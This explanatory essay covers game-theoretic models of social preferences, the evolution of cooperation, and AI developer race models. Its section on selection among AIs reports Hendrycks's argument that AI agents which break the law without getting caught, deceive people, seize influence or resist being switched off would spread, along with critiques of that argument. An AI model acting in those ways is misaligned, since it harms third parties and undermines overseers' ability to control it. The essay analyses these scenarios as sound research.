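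People may also sometimes choose the option they like less. Economists usually assume that such errors are more common when the options are close in value, so a player who gains a cent by defecting will often cooperate by mistake, while one who gains 1,000 dollars rarely will. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that adding random error to their model could explain many of the contributions it fails to predict.

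Random error cannot replace social preferences as an explanation for cooperation, however. *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 96 Zurich students each chose a move as first player and a reply to each possible first move. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 50, 30, 10 and 5 points, with 10 points worth 3 Swiss francs. Defecting gained a student 20 points against a cooperator but only 5 against a defector, so selfish students who erred at random should have cooperated more often with defectors than with cooperators. Instead, 47 per cent cooperated with a cooperator and 16 per cent with a defector.

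### What each formula fits

Fehr and Schmidt chose the spread of weights in their model to match behaviour in ultimatum games. They assumed that 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent an α of 0.5, 30 per cent an α of 1, and 10 per cent an α of 4. They assumed a β of 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.25 for another 30 per cent, and 0.6 for the remaining 40 per cent.

They then applied these figures to other games. When five responders compete for one offer, the model predicts that they will accept an offer of zero if at least one of them has an α of 0, which should be true of 83 per cent of groups. In an experiment of this kind, 71 per cent of responders accepted an offer of zero by the last round. In a typical public goods game with four players, where each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to everyone, one player with a β below one half is enough to rule out any contributions in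 equilibrium. More than 97 per cent of groups would have at least one such player. Across 12 sets of results, 73 per cent of subjects gave nothing in the last round, as the model predicts, but the other 27 per cent still contributed.

Fehr and Schmidt had not seen the Zurich experiment when they chose their figures, so it is a useful further check on them. With the experiment's payoffs, a player returns cooperation if β is at least four ninths. The assumed distribution puts 40 per cent of people above that level, close to the 47 per cent who returned cooperation in the experiment.

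The model fits the dictator game badly. It predicts that a dictator gives exactly half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, but in one study about 60 per cent of subjects gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt can fix this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster as the gap widens. They also acknowledge that the model does not describe how behaviour changes from round to round.

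Inequality aversion and the bonus also rule out cooperating with a known defector, but 15 of the 96 Zurich students did so. Altruism does not explain the larger group of 36 who returned cooperation and punished defection, because with the payoffs in that experiment, an altruist who cared enough to return cooperation would also have cooperated with a defector.

Homo moralis can accommodate 33 of those 36, which is surprising given the table above. It fails only with the three who defected as first player. Miettinen and colleagues apply κ to a complete plan for both roles, because each student was equally likely to move first or second. Someone who plans to cooperate first and return cooperation can also plan to defect on defectors. If everybody followed this plan, nobody would defect first, so nobody would have to defect in reply. How homo moralis treats a known defector therefore depends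 on whether the player imagines everyone making the same move or everyone following the same plan.

Players' expectations of others also matter. Of the students who returned cooperation, 92 per cent also cooperated first, compared with 29 per cent of those who always defected as second player. If players predicted others correctly, inequality-averse people should be more reluctant than selfish ones to cooperate first, because they have more to fear from being exploited. But the students who returned cooperation expected, on average, 67 per cent of others to do the same, while those who always defected expected 35 per cent. The formula fits much better when it uses each student's own expectations instead of the true average.

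### Envy and rivalry

Caring about other people's payoffs doesn't always make people more cooperative. Envy, spite and rivalry are social preferences too, and they can cause conflict where strong egoism predicts peace.

In the repeated game's lopsided bargain, Column defects in every third round and averages 2.33 dollars to Row's 1.33. If Row is a patient strong egoist, Row prefers this to permanent defection, which pays 1 dollar a round. But Row is a dollar behind in the average round, so an envious Row's utility is 1.33 − α. If α is above one third, Row prefers permanent defection, even though both players then earn less. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, 70 per cent of people have an α that high.

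Rivalry corresponds to a negative β, meaning that a player enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but leave them out because they would hardly change the outcome of the games in the paper. Rivalrous players can matter in other games. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3.20 dollars each and the other payoffs stay at 3, 1 and 0. Defecting against a cooperator now pays less than cooperating, so a strong egoist cooperates with a cooperator. A player with a β of −0.1 defects, because defecting is worth 3.30 to them: the 3 dollars plus 0.30 for the pleasure of a 3-dollar lead.

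Moral concern and ill will can also coexist. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger sorted laboratory subjects into two or three types. Every type showed some Kantian concern, combined with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or of both. In an earlier version (2021), they described one of two types as combining Kantian morality with spite.

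### Can the formulas fit anything?

Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, objects that Fehr and Schmidt's theory has so many adjustable parameters that it can predict anything from fierce competition to full cooperation. A good fit is little evidence for the theory if an economist chooses the parameters after seeing the results. Binmore and Shaked, in *Experimental Economics*, argue that Fehr and Schmidt's data do not support their claims. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, call this critique deeply flawed and present a large body of experiments in support of inequality aversion. But evidence that people dislike inequality does not show that economists can predict how strong that dislike will be in a new game.

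Fehr and Schmidt's account of a public goods game with punishment illustrates the problem. They use their spread of weights to explain why about 80 per cent of subjects contributed everything. The explanation works only if at least one player in the group has a β of 0.6 or more, and 40 per cent of their assumed population has a β of exactly 0.6. The ultimatum offers show only that these people's β is above 0.5. A value of 0.55 would have matched the offers equally well, but then nobody would have met the condition.

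The objection is weaker against the formula itself. No permitted values of α and β can make a player cooperate with a known defector in the 3-2-1-0 game, so the 15 students in Zurich count against it. An economist can also measure a person's weights in one game and use them to predict that person's choices in another. Fehr and Schmidt proposed this test, and inequality aversion has not done well on it. Miettinen and colleagues report that the correlations between people's choices in different games do not fit the model if people have correct beliefs about others.

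Another answer is to penalise flexible models. Miettinen and colleagues scored each model by the share of students whose choices it fitted, minus the share of possible choices it allowed. They divided the students into four groups by their replies as second player, and gave each group its own weights. The table shows five of the six models they compared. In the reciprocity model, by Charness and Rabin, a player can care less about the other if the other misbehaves.

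| Model | Adjustable weights | Students whose choices fit | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong egoism | 0 | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | 1 | 40% | 0.02 |
| Inequality aversion | 2 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 76% | 0.26 |
| Homo moralis | 1 | 70% | 0.33 |

Altruism fits more students than strong egoism but ranks below it after the penalty for allowing so many other choices. Homo moralis ranks first. However, when Miettinen and colleagues gave all 96 students the same weights and allowed for random error, the best estimate of κ was zero and inequality aversion ranked first. The evidence for some kind of social preference is therefore much stronger than for any one formula.

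### When the wording changes

People cooperate more in a Prisoner's Dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". If a new name can change a person's weights, weights measured in the laboratory may be useless elsewhere. Fehr and Schmidt reply that the name may instead change what people expect others to do. In a game with two equilibria, someone with a β of 0.4 will cooperate if the word "community" makes them expect cooperation, and defect if "Wall Street" makes them expect defection.

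This is a good reply for that experiment, but Fehr and Schmidt also cite evidence that people dislike inequality to a different degree with a friend than with a stranger in business. A change in expectations doesn't explain that difference. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that estimates for language models also shift with framing.

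A further difficulty with Homo moralis is that "doing the same" depends on what the actions are called. In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, Salonia (2025) imagines two players who each choose left, middle or right. Both get a dollar if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise they get nothing. A player with a κ of 1 chooses left, the only action that pays if both choose it. Swapping the names "middle" and "right" for one of the players doesn't change what they can earn. But every action now pays if both players choose the one with the same name, so the player has no special reason to choose left. Salonia proposes asking instead what would happen if the other player made an equal sacrifice, which doesn't depend on names.

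### Commitments without a price

Sen objects that someone who keeps a commitment may not be satisfying a preference at all. Salonia's game supports part of this. The player with a κ of 1 chooses left when they think the other is equally likely to choose left or middle, in which case left gives an even chance of a dollar and middle gives nothing. The player also chooses left when they think the other will choose middle or right, although left then gives nothing and the alternatives give an even chance of a dollar. No consistent ranking of the possible payments could explain both choices. Homo moralis can describe this player because it ranks actions, but inequality aversion and the bonus cannot, because they rank outcomes.

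But a player with a κ below 1 will still stop returning cooperation if the temptation is large enough. Suppose the temptation in the running example rises above 3 dollars while the other payoffs stay the same. The player with a κ of 0.6 and the player with a bonus of 1.50 dollars both stop once it passes 3.50 dollars, and the player with a β of 0.6 stops once it passes 5 dollars. Someone who is committed in Sen's sense and has given their word would not reconsider at any of these amounts.

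Most people seem to defect once the gain from doing so is large enough, since most players in Gächter and colleagues' eight games switched strategy as the payoffs changed. The few who returned cooperation every time may have been following a rule, or they may have given others' payoffs so much weight that none of the eight games tempted them enough to defect.

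## How the mix of types decides the outcome, and which types competition favours

A player with the mutual-cooperation bonus wants to match the partner's move but usually has to choose before seeing it, so the choice depends on how likely the player thinks the partner is to cooperate.

### The cooperation threshold

Let p be the probability, in the player's own estimate, that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating then has an expected utility of p(R + b) + (1 − p)S, and defecting has one of pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

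p(R + b − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what the player gains by returning cooperation, weighted by its probability. On the right is what the player loses by cooperating with a defector. Solving for p gives the cooperation threshold, the lowest probability of meeting a cooperator at which this player will cooperate:

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R + b − T)).

In the 3-2-1-0 game, P − S is 1 and R − T is −1. With a bonus of 1.50 dollars, p* is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. With a bonus of 2 dollars, it is 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

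Now suppose everybody knows what share of people are conditional cooperators, but nobody can identify them. Strong egoists always defect, so the chance of meeting a cooperator can't exceed that share. The table shows how many people can cooperate in equilibrium.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Bonus of 1.50 dollars (p* = two thirds) | Bonus of 2 dollars (p* = one half) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | nobody | nobody |
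| 65% | nobody | up to 65% |
| 70% | up to 70% | up to 70% |

In the middle row, with the smaller bonus, nearly two people in three would prefer to return cooperation, but they all defect. Someone who recorded only their moves would conclude that the whole population was selfish. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, call such preferences "dormant". Two more conditional cooperators in every hundred people would make cooperation possible, though not certain, because universal defection would remain an equilibrium.

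When people have different thresholds, a small change can also spread. In a population where 45 per cent have a bonus of 2 dollars, 25 per cent have a bonus of 1.50 dollars and 30 per cent are egoists, cooperation by 70 per cent is an equilibrium. If 5 per cent of the population then moves from the second group to the egoists, only 65 per cent are left to cooperate, which is too few for the rest of the second group to keep cooperating. When they stop, only 45 per cent are left, which is too few for the first group, so cooperation falls to zero.

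### Bad behaviour driving out good

Brennan and Buchanan give a harsher example in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 dollar if the other cooperates and 20 dollars if the other defects. The players are mildly altruistic and value each dollar the other receives at ten cents. This is enough to stop them from hurting a cooperator to gain 1 dollar, but it makes up for little of the 20 dollars they lose by cooperating with a defector. Brennan and Buchanan put the threshold at 90 per cent, which means that a player loses nine times as much utility by cooperating with a defector as they gain by cooperating with a cooperator.

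Brennan and Buchanan reach the same conclusion as Thomas Hobbes did in the seventeenth century. Hobbes granted that the wicked might be fewer than the righteous, but argued that "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting" everybody. Brennan and Buchanan compare this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good.

Larger groups make the problem worse. Suppose one person faces ten others, and a single defector among them is enough to cancel the gains from cooperating. If each of the ten has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all ten do is about 35 per cent. For the chance that all ten cooperate to reach 90 per cent, each would need a 99 per cent chance of cooperating. Brennan and Buchanan add that the other nine may be willing to cooperate at first, but will stop when they see the defector doing better, because they want their fair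 share.

Ill will can spread in a similar way. In another of their examples, M spends a fifth of his income on harming N, and each dollar does a dollar's worth of harm. N has no feelings about M, but she saves 20 cents for every dollar she cuts from his income. If N can't tell which of her neighbours are like M, she may treat all of them a little spitefully.

But kindness can be just as contagious, as Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge by citing Gary Becker's theory of altruism. If A gives B a quarter of every extra dollar A receives, even a selfish B will spend a dollar on anything that brings A more than four dollars. Brennan and Buchanan think this contagion breaks down easily once altruists become fewer or people lose track of who is helping whom, but they don't show that the bad kind is more common.

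### How a few cooperators can discipline egoists

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain why people in experiments cooperate for much of a game that has a known last round. In its first model, Row is selfish, but Column thinks there is a small chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move. Once Row departs from tit-for-tat, Column knows that Row is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat until near the end. Column may suspect this but cooperates anyway, because an imitator rewards cooperation just as a real tit-for-tat player would.

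Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit. This limit depends on how likely Column thinks it is that Row is a tit-for-tat player, but not on the length of the game. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs and a 10 per cent chance of a tit-for-tat player, their formula implies that a selfish Row is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as more than 82 rounds remain, which covers more than 900 rounds of a 1,000-round game. With a 1 per cent chance, the threshold rises to 802 remaining rounds. They point out that these limits are loose, so cooperation could last longer.

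Even if Column knows that Row is selfish, Row will keep pretending otherwise as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Column will go along with the pretence, because both earn more that way.

The result depends on which kind of cooperator the players have in mind. In a long enough game, the suspicion that somebody plays tit-for-tat guarantees a good deal of cooperation. In a second model, each player instead thinks there is a small chance that the other is a conditional cooperator who "enjoys" mutual cooperation, which amounts to having the bonus. Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed, because cooperating until the last few rounds and defecting throughout are both equilibria. If only one of the players might have the bonus, both defect in every round.

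In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this theory of reputation in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

### What decides which way a game goes

A minority of either type can therefore change how the majority behaves. Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that the game's incentives determine which type has this effect. A few egoists can make everyone act selfishly if their behaviour gives the others a reason to copy them, and a few people who care about others can produce cooperation if the egoists have a reason to copy them.

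The order of moves alone can reverse the incentives. Suppose 60 per cent of people are conditional cooperators with a bonus of 1.50 dollars and the rest are egoists. If both players move at once, nobody cooperates, because 60 per cent is below the threshold of two thirds. Now suppose that, with the same people and payoffs, one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. An egoist who moves first and defects gets 1 dollar, since both types defect in reply. An egoist who cooperates has a 60 per cent chance of getting 2 dollars, which is worth 1.20 on average. Egoists therefore cooperate when they move first, as do conditional cooperators, and 60 per cent of second players cooperate in reply, so 80 per cent of all moves are cooperative.

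Punishment has a similar effect. In the four-player public goods game, an egoist gains 50 cents from each dollar withheld, so he does best to contribute everything if somebody will reliably take away more than that. Without punishment, a disappointed cooperator can respond only by contributing less, which also hurts the other cooperators. Ostrom reports experiments in the United States, Switzerland and Japan in which the people who initially trusted others least were more willing to pay for a system of sanctions, and often became strong cooperators once they had one.

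The loss from being exploited also matters, as it does in repeated games. If S in the running example falls from 0 to −7 dollars, the threshold for a player with a bonus of 1.50 dollars rises from two thirds to 94 per cent. Compensating each victim with 50 cents instead raises S from 0 to 0.50 dollars and lowers the threshold to one half. Insurance for people who get cheated can thus increase cooperation without punishing cheats, because it makes trusting a stranger less risky.

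### When expecting selfishness produces it

The threshold applies to what players believe about each other, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of people are conditional cooperators with a threshold of two thirds, but everyone thinks the figure is 60 per cent. They all defect. They then see only defection, which fits their belief but would also fit the belief that nobody is a conditional cooperator. They could discover the mistake only if somebody cooperated and accepted the likely loss.

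Ostrom describes an experiment by Michael Cain that shows the effect of such expectations. Cain had people play a dictator game, then classed those who kept at least 70 per cent of the money as "stingy" and those who gave away at least 30 per cent as "nice". He told players their partner's type before they played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nice players cooperated 69 per cent of the time with other nice players, but only 39 per cent with stingy ones. Stingy players tended to predict that everyone would defect, while nice players expected other nice players to cooperate. If selfish people generally think others are selfish, they will often find evidence for it, because people who know their reputation are more likely to defect on them.

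Bad experience may also change what people want. T. K. Ahn, Ostrom and James Walker asked 136 people who had just played a single Prisoner's Dilemma to rank its outcomes, and 40 per cent ranked mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator. In a later study, 72 people played 12 rounds with changing partners, many of whom defected, and only 19 per cent gave that ranking afterwards. Ostrom concludes that the experience weakened their norms without destroying them. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different people playing different games. People who have just defected several times may also rank the outcomes so that their defections look reasonable.

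### Which preferences spread

So far, the number of egoists in the population has been fixed, but competition might increase it if egoists earn more than other people and those who earn more have more children, hire more staff or attract more imitators. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In this approach, people choose according to their preferences, including any bonus or sense of fairness, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. For example, a conditional cooperator may enjoy a bonus of 1.50 dollars from mutual cooperation, which affects their choices but isn't counted in their material payoff.

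The table uses the 3-2-1-0 game and a population in which 70 per cent are conditional cooperators with a threshold of two thirds. In the last row, each person has a 60 per cent chance of getting a partner of their own type and otherwise meets somebody at random.

| How people meet | Average earnings of a conditional cooperator | Average earnings of an egoist |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with types hidden | 1.40 dollars | 2.40 dollars |
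| At random, with types visible | 1.70 dollars | 1.00 dollar |
| Often with their own type, with types hidden | 1.76 dollars | 1.56 dollars |

In the first row, the conditional cooperators cooperate with everyone and the egoists take advantage of them. Egoism spreads until the share of conditional cooperators drops below two thirds. After that everyone defects and earns 1 dollar, so neither type has an advantage. Ao and Wu summarise the literature as showing that random matching with hidden types "weakly" favours people who maximise their material payoff, meaning that they never do worse than others and sometimes do better. Ostrom, following Güth and Hartmut Kliemt's analysis of a trust game, reports the stronger result that only egoists survive in a large population when nobody has any information about types.

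The outcome reverses when players can see each other's types. Conditional cooperators then cooperate with each other and defect on egoists, so the egoists have nobody to exploit. Conditional cooperators earn more even when they are rare. If they are 5 per cent of the population, they earn 1.05 dollars on average, while egoists earn 1 dollar.

In the last row, types are hidden again, but cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would under random matching. With these payoffs, they earn more than egoists whenever the chance of being guaranteed a partner of one's own type is above one half, provided they expect enough cooperation to cooperate at all. Alger and Weibull's homo moralis comes from this kind of reasoning. In their model, evolution favours a larger moral weight the more often players meet their own type.

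Real people's types are partly visible to others. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can benefit its owner because others can see signs of it, such as a blush, and so trust that person. Frank, Gilovich and Regan found some support for this, as people who had talked face to face could predict significantly better than chance who would cooperate. According to Ostrom, any signal more accurate than a guess lets trustworthy types survive as a substantial part of the population, alongside some egoists.

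Frank also recognised that egoists have a reason to fake the signal. Ao and Wu cite an argument by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that successful signals attract mimics until people stop relying on them, after which new signals may appear and attract new mimics. Ed Hopkins suggested that altruistic behaviour can be the signal if it requires a large enough sacrifice, since fewer egoists will then think it worth faking.

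Institutions can do some of this sorting. Ostrom found that groups that have managed forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations tend to have clear rules about who belongs and monitors who answer to the members. The membership rules let cooperators choose each other, and the monitors make cheating harder to hide. Because these groups all survived, their record can't show how often similar groups fail.

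### Who ends up in power

Competition for office may select for different traits than competition for money. Brennan and Buchanan compare political positions to a monopoly licence that the state sells at auction. The highest bidder will be whoever expects to make the most profit from the licence. Similarly, they argue, the people who fight hardest for power will be those who most want to use it. Someone who would govern exactly as the citizens wish has less to gain from winning, so they will spend less on the campaign.

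The argument is about intensity of desire, which is different from selfishness. Brennan and Buchanan say that officials will pursue personal projects, "be these moral or otherwise", so the winner could as easily be an incorruptible zealot as a corrupt egoist. An election also differs from an auction because the voters choose among the bidders. If voters can recognise a candidate who wants to exploit them, they can vote for someone else, just as conditional cooperators defect against players they recognise as egoists. Brennan and Buchanan offer no data on how often voters manage this. Their claim is more convincing for appointments that depend on years of manoeuvring inside a party or company, where few outsiders are watching.

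### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs are likely to be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. He adds that AI generations can be very short, so selection that takes thousands of years in animals might take hours.

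For the second premise, he imagines companies giving their AI agents goals and side-constraints. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and also break the law when that is safe and profitable, so he expects it to do better and other companies to copy it. He expects similar advantages for agents that are good at deceiving people, gaining influence or making themselves hard to switch off.

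Hendrycks then considers whether the mechanisms that sustain cooperation among humans would protect humans from AIs. He thinks reciprocity would protect humans only while they have something to offer, and gives the example that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. AIs that favoured their relatives would favour each other, because they resemble one another far more than they resemble humans. Greater intelligence might lead AIs to better morals, but only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs choose to act on them.

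He uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, regardless of what the system wants or whether it wants anything. This is different from strong egoism. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly in this sense. By that standard, a thoroughly obedient AI could be selfish if its obedience made companies buy more copies of it. The argument therefore doesn't show that AIs will pursue their own payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma unless doing so also gets them copied.

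Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Boudry's shorter essay on the same argument, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), compares AIs to dogs, which vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates. But humans decide which dogs breed, and mostly choose the friendly ones. Boudry thinks only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, whereas developers, customers and regulators select AIs deliberately. Competition need not make products dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety.

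*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that people select AI for usefulness, so the more likely fault is sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing the user. Hendrycks had also listed sycophancy among the traits that might help an AI spread.

Domestication is a good answer to the fear that AIs will turn on their owners, but a poor one to Hendrycks's example of the two companies, where the owner wants an agent that breaks the law without getting caught. The victims are other people, who have no say in which agent the company buys. Airline passengers, by contrast, can demand safety because they are the customers and would die in the crash. Boudry himself notes that breeders have selected some dogs for aggression, which shows that domestication serves whatever the breeder wants.

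The reply also depends on humans continuing to control the breeding. Boudry wrote in 2025 that GPT-4 was not spawning GPT-5 on its own, and he agrees with Hendrycks that letting superintelligent AIs compete in a truly Darwinian setting could be very dangerous. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing role in designing their successors. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says training is still the most salient selection pressure on the most powerful systems. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on an objective that its developers chose. Whether training favours selfish play depends mainly on what the objective rewards.

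Another weakness is the claim that an agent with more options does better. This is true of an agent acting alone, who can ignore an option they don't need. In a game, others respond to what a player *might* do, so an agent that can't cheat may attract partners who would avoid one that can. Working out which effect is larger takes a model. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), an economist's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, finds Hendrycks's verbal argument unconvincing and asks why nobody has written down a model.

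Several people have since done so. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that reproduce only to the extent that humans reciprocate. Selection in this model can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone. Ao and Wu model the side-constraints directly.

### AI that can only cooperate

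In Ao and Wu's model, people play a single Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Some are egoists and the rest are conditional cooperators with a bonus, and nobody can see anyone else's type. Each person first chooses between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which makes the move its user prefers. Each then sees which AI the other chose, and any player with an unconstrained AI picks a move.

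With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, a bonus of 1.50 dollars and a population split equally between egoists and conditional cooperators, everybody defects without AI, because the share of conditional cooperators is below the threshold of two thirds. If a conditional cooperator adopts the moral AI, other conditional cooperators see that it must cooperate and cooperate in return, giving the adopter a utility of 3.50. Egoists exploit it, leaving the adopter with nothing. If nobody else has adopted the moral AI, its expected utility is 3.50 multiplied by the share of conditional cooperators, compared with 1 from mutual defection. It is worth adopting when that share is above two sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

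Not all conditional cooperators adopt it. As more do, each new adopter can change the behaviour of fewer others, and adoption stops when conditional cooperators find both AIs equally attractive. Egoists never adopt it, because they would lose the chance to defect. When half the population are conditional cooperators, the result is as follows.

| Who | Share of the population | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
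| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 30% | 1.00 dollar |
| Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI | 20% | 1.30 dollars |
| Egoists with the unconstrained AI | 50% | 1.60 dollars |

Everyone earned 1 dollar when everybody defected. With the moral AI, nobody earns less than that, and the average rises to 1.36 dollars. The moral AI has activated preferences that previously had no effect on behaviour. But egoists gain the most, so egoism spreads under the indirect evolutionary approach. When conditional cooperators are down to 40 per cent of the population, only 16 per cent of the population use the moral AI. As the share of conditional cooperators falls towards 29 per cent, use of the moral AI falls to zero and everybody defects again. Without the moral AI, everybody would have defected throughout, but half the population would still be conditional cooperators.

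Ao and Wu point out that this resembles Hendrycks's conclusion but reverses his reasoning. Hendrycks thinks constraints lose because they are a handicap. In Ao and Wu's model, people adopt the constraint because it is valuable, and its success then reduces the number of people who want it.

They also test imperfect versions of the technology. If people can see the other side's AI only 80 per cent of the time, the moral AI persuades fewer partners, so there is less cooperation at first. There is also less erosion, because users give up on the moral AI once conditional cooperators fall to about 36 per cent. If the moral AI instead leaves its user free to defect 10 per cent of the time, it becomes slightly more attractive, and the erosion continues until conditional cooperators fall to about 27 per cent. Visibility is already an issue in practice. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication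 between AI agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" stating its identity, provider and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify what the agent cannot do.

The model's weakest assumption is that the better-paid type becomes more common, and it includes no estimate of how fast. If people mostly learn their values from parents or religion, this shift might take generations, and the technology and the law would change long before it finished. The short-run result, that a visible constraint can produce cooperation among people who would otherwise defect, doesn't depend on this assumption.

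The erosion also depends on players being unable to refuse a partner. Ao and Wu consider what happens if either player can refuse to play after seeing the other's AI. If one refuses, both get a fixed amount, such as 50 cents. In one equilibrium, everybody, including the egoists, uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. An egoist who switched to the unconstrained AI would find no partners and earn 50 cents instead of 2 dollars. Egoists and conditional cooperators earn the same, so the share of conditional cooperators no longer falls.

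But a right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. Suppose that only the conditional cooperators use the moral AI and that they refuse everybody else. If they are 20 per cent of the population, they earn 2 dollars when they meet each other and 50 cents otherwise, for an average of 80 cents. The egoists earn 1 dollar when they defect on each other and 50 cents when they are refused, for an average of 90 cents. This is also an equilibrium, and because the egoists earn more, cooperative preferences continue to erode. Without the right to refuse, nobody would use the moral AI when conditional cooperators are this rare, and the erosion would stop.

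## AI developers in models of a race

Ao and Wu's players choose between AI systems that others have built. The companies and states that build these systems face a dilemma between spending time and money on safety and using them to get ahead of rivals. Most formal models treat these developers as strong egoists or close to it. The effect of this assumption is easiest to see with a single developer.

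### One developer's decision

In a made-up example, a developer can gain 10 million dollars by skipping some safety tests, but this adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the developer 200 million dollars and other people 10 billion. A strong egoist counts only its own expected loss of 2 million, so it skips the tests. A developer that gives other people's losses a tenth of the weight of its own adds another 10 million, which brings the expected loss to 12 million, so it keeps the tests.

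A weight of just over 8 per cent would be enough, far below the one half an altruist needs in the 3-2-1-0 game, because giving up 10 million dollars here spares other people an expected loss of 100 million dollars. Even slight concern for strangers can therefore change a decision about a large disaster.

But this developer only narrowly prefers to run the tests, so mild overconfidence can change its decision. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, its expected loss falls to 9.6 million and it skips the tests. The problem grows with the number of developers, since one that skips the tests is enough to cause a disaster. If five developers have the same concern for others, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of underestimating the risk by this much, the chance that at least one skips the tests is 67 per cent.

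Rivalry can also reverse the decision without changing anybody's values. If running the tests would also cost the developer 3 million dollars in lost customers, skipping them is worth 13 million, which is more than the expected loss. The developer may also suspect that if it holds back, a rival will take the same risk. Suppose only one of them will release a system, and a disaster would do the same damage whoever caused it. Caution then reduces the expected loss only if the rival is cautious too. Once the chance that the rival goes ahead exceeds one in six, the expected loss that caution avoids is less than the 10 million gained by skipping the tests, so the developer skips them.

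Concern for others can be a reason to hurry. Suppose the rival is certain to go ahead, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster. A developer who skips the tests and gets there first, with a 1 per cent risk, halves the danger. A developer who cares about others values this reduction at 12 million dollars, on top of the 10 million gained, while the strong egoist values it at only 2 million. The more caring developer therefore has the stronger reason to race, if it is right about the rival. Two developers who each believe the other is certain to go ahead at the higher risk will both race.

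### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so teams gain little by cutting safety.

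A team's utility is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all n teams are equally careful, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But if it would have won anyway, it has also made a disaster slightly more likely, which costs it the same tiny amount multiplied by 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

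s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an e of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent.

The next table keeps two teams and a µ of 1, and varies enmity and what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
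|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut safety to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

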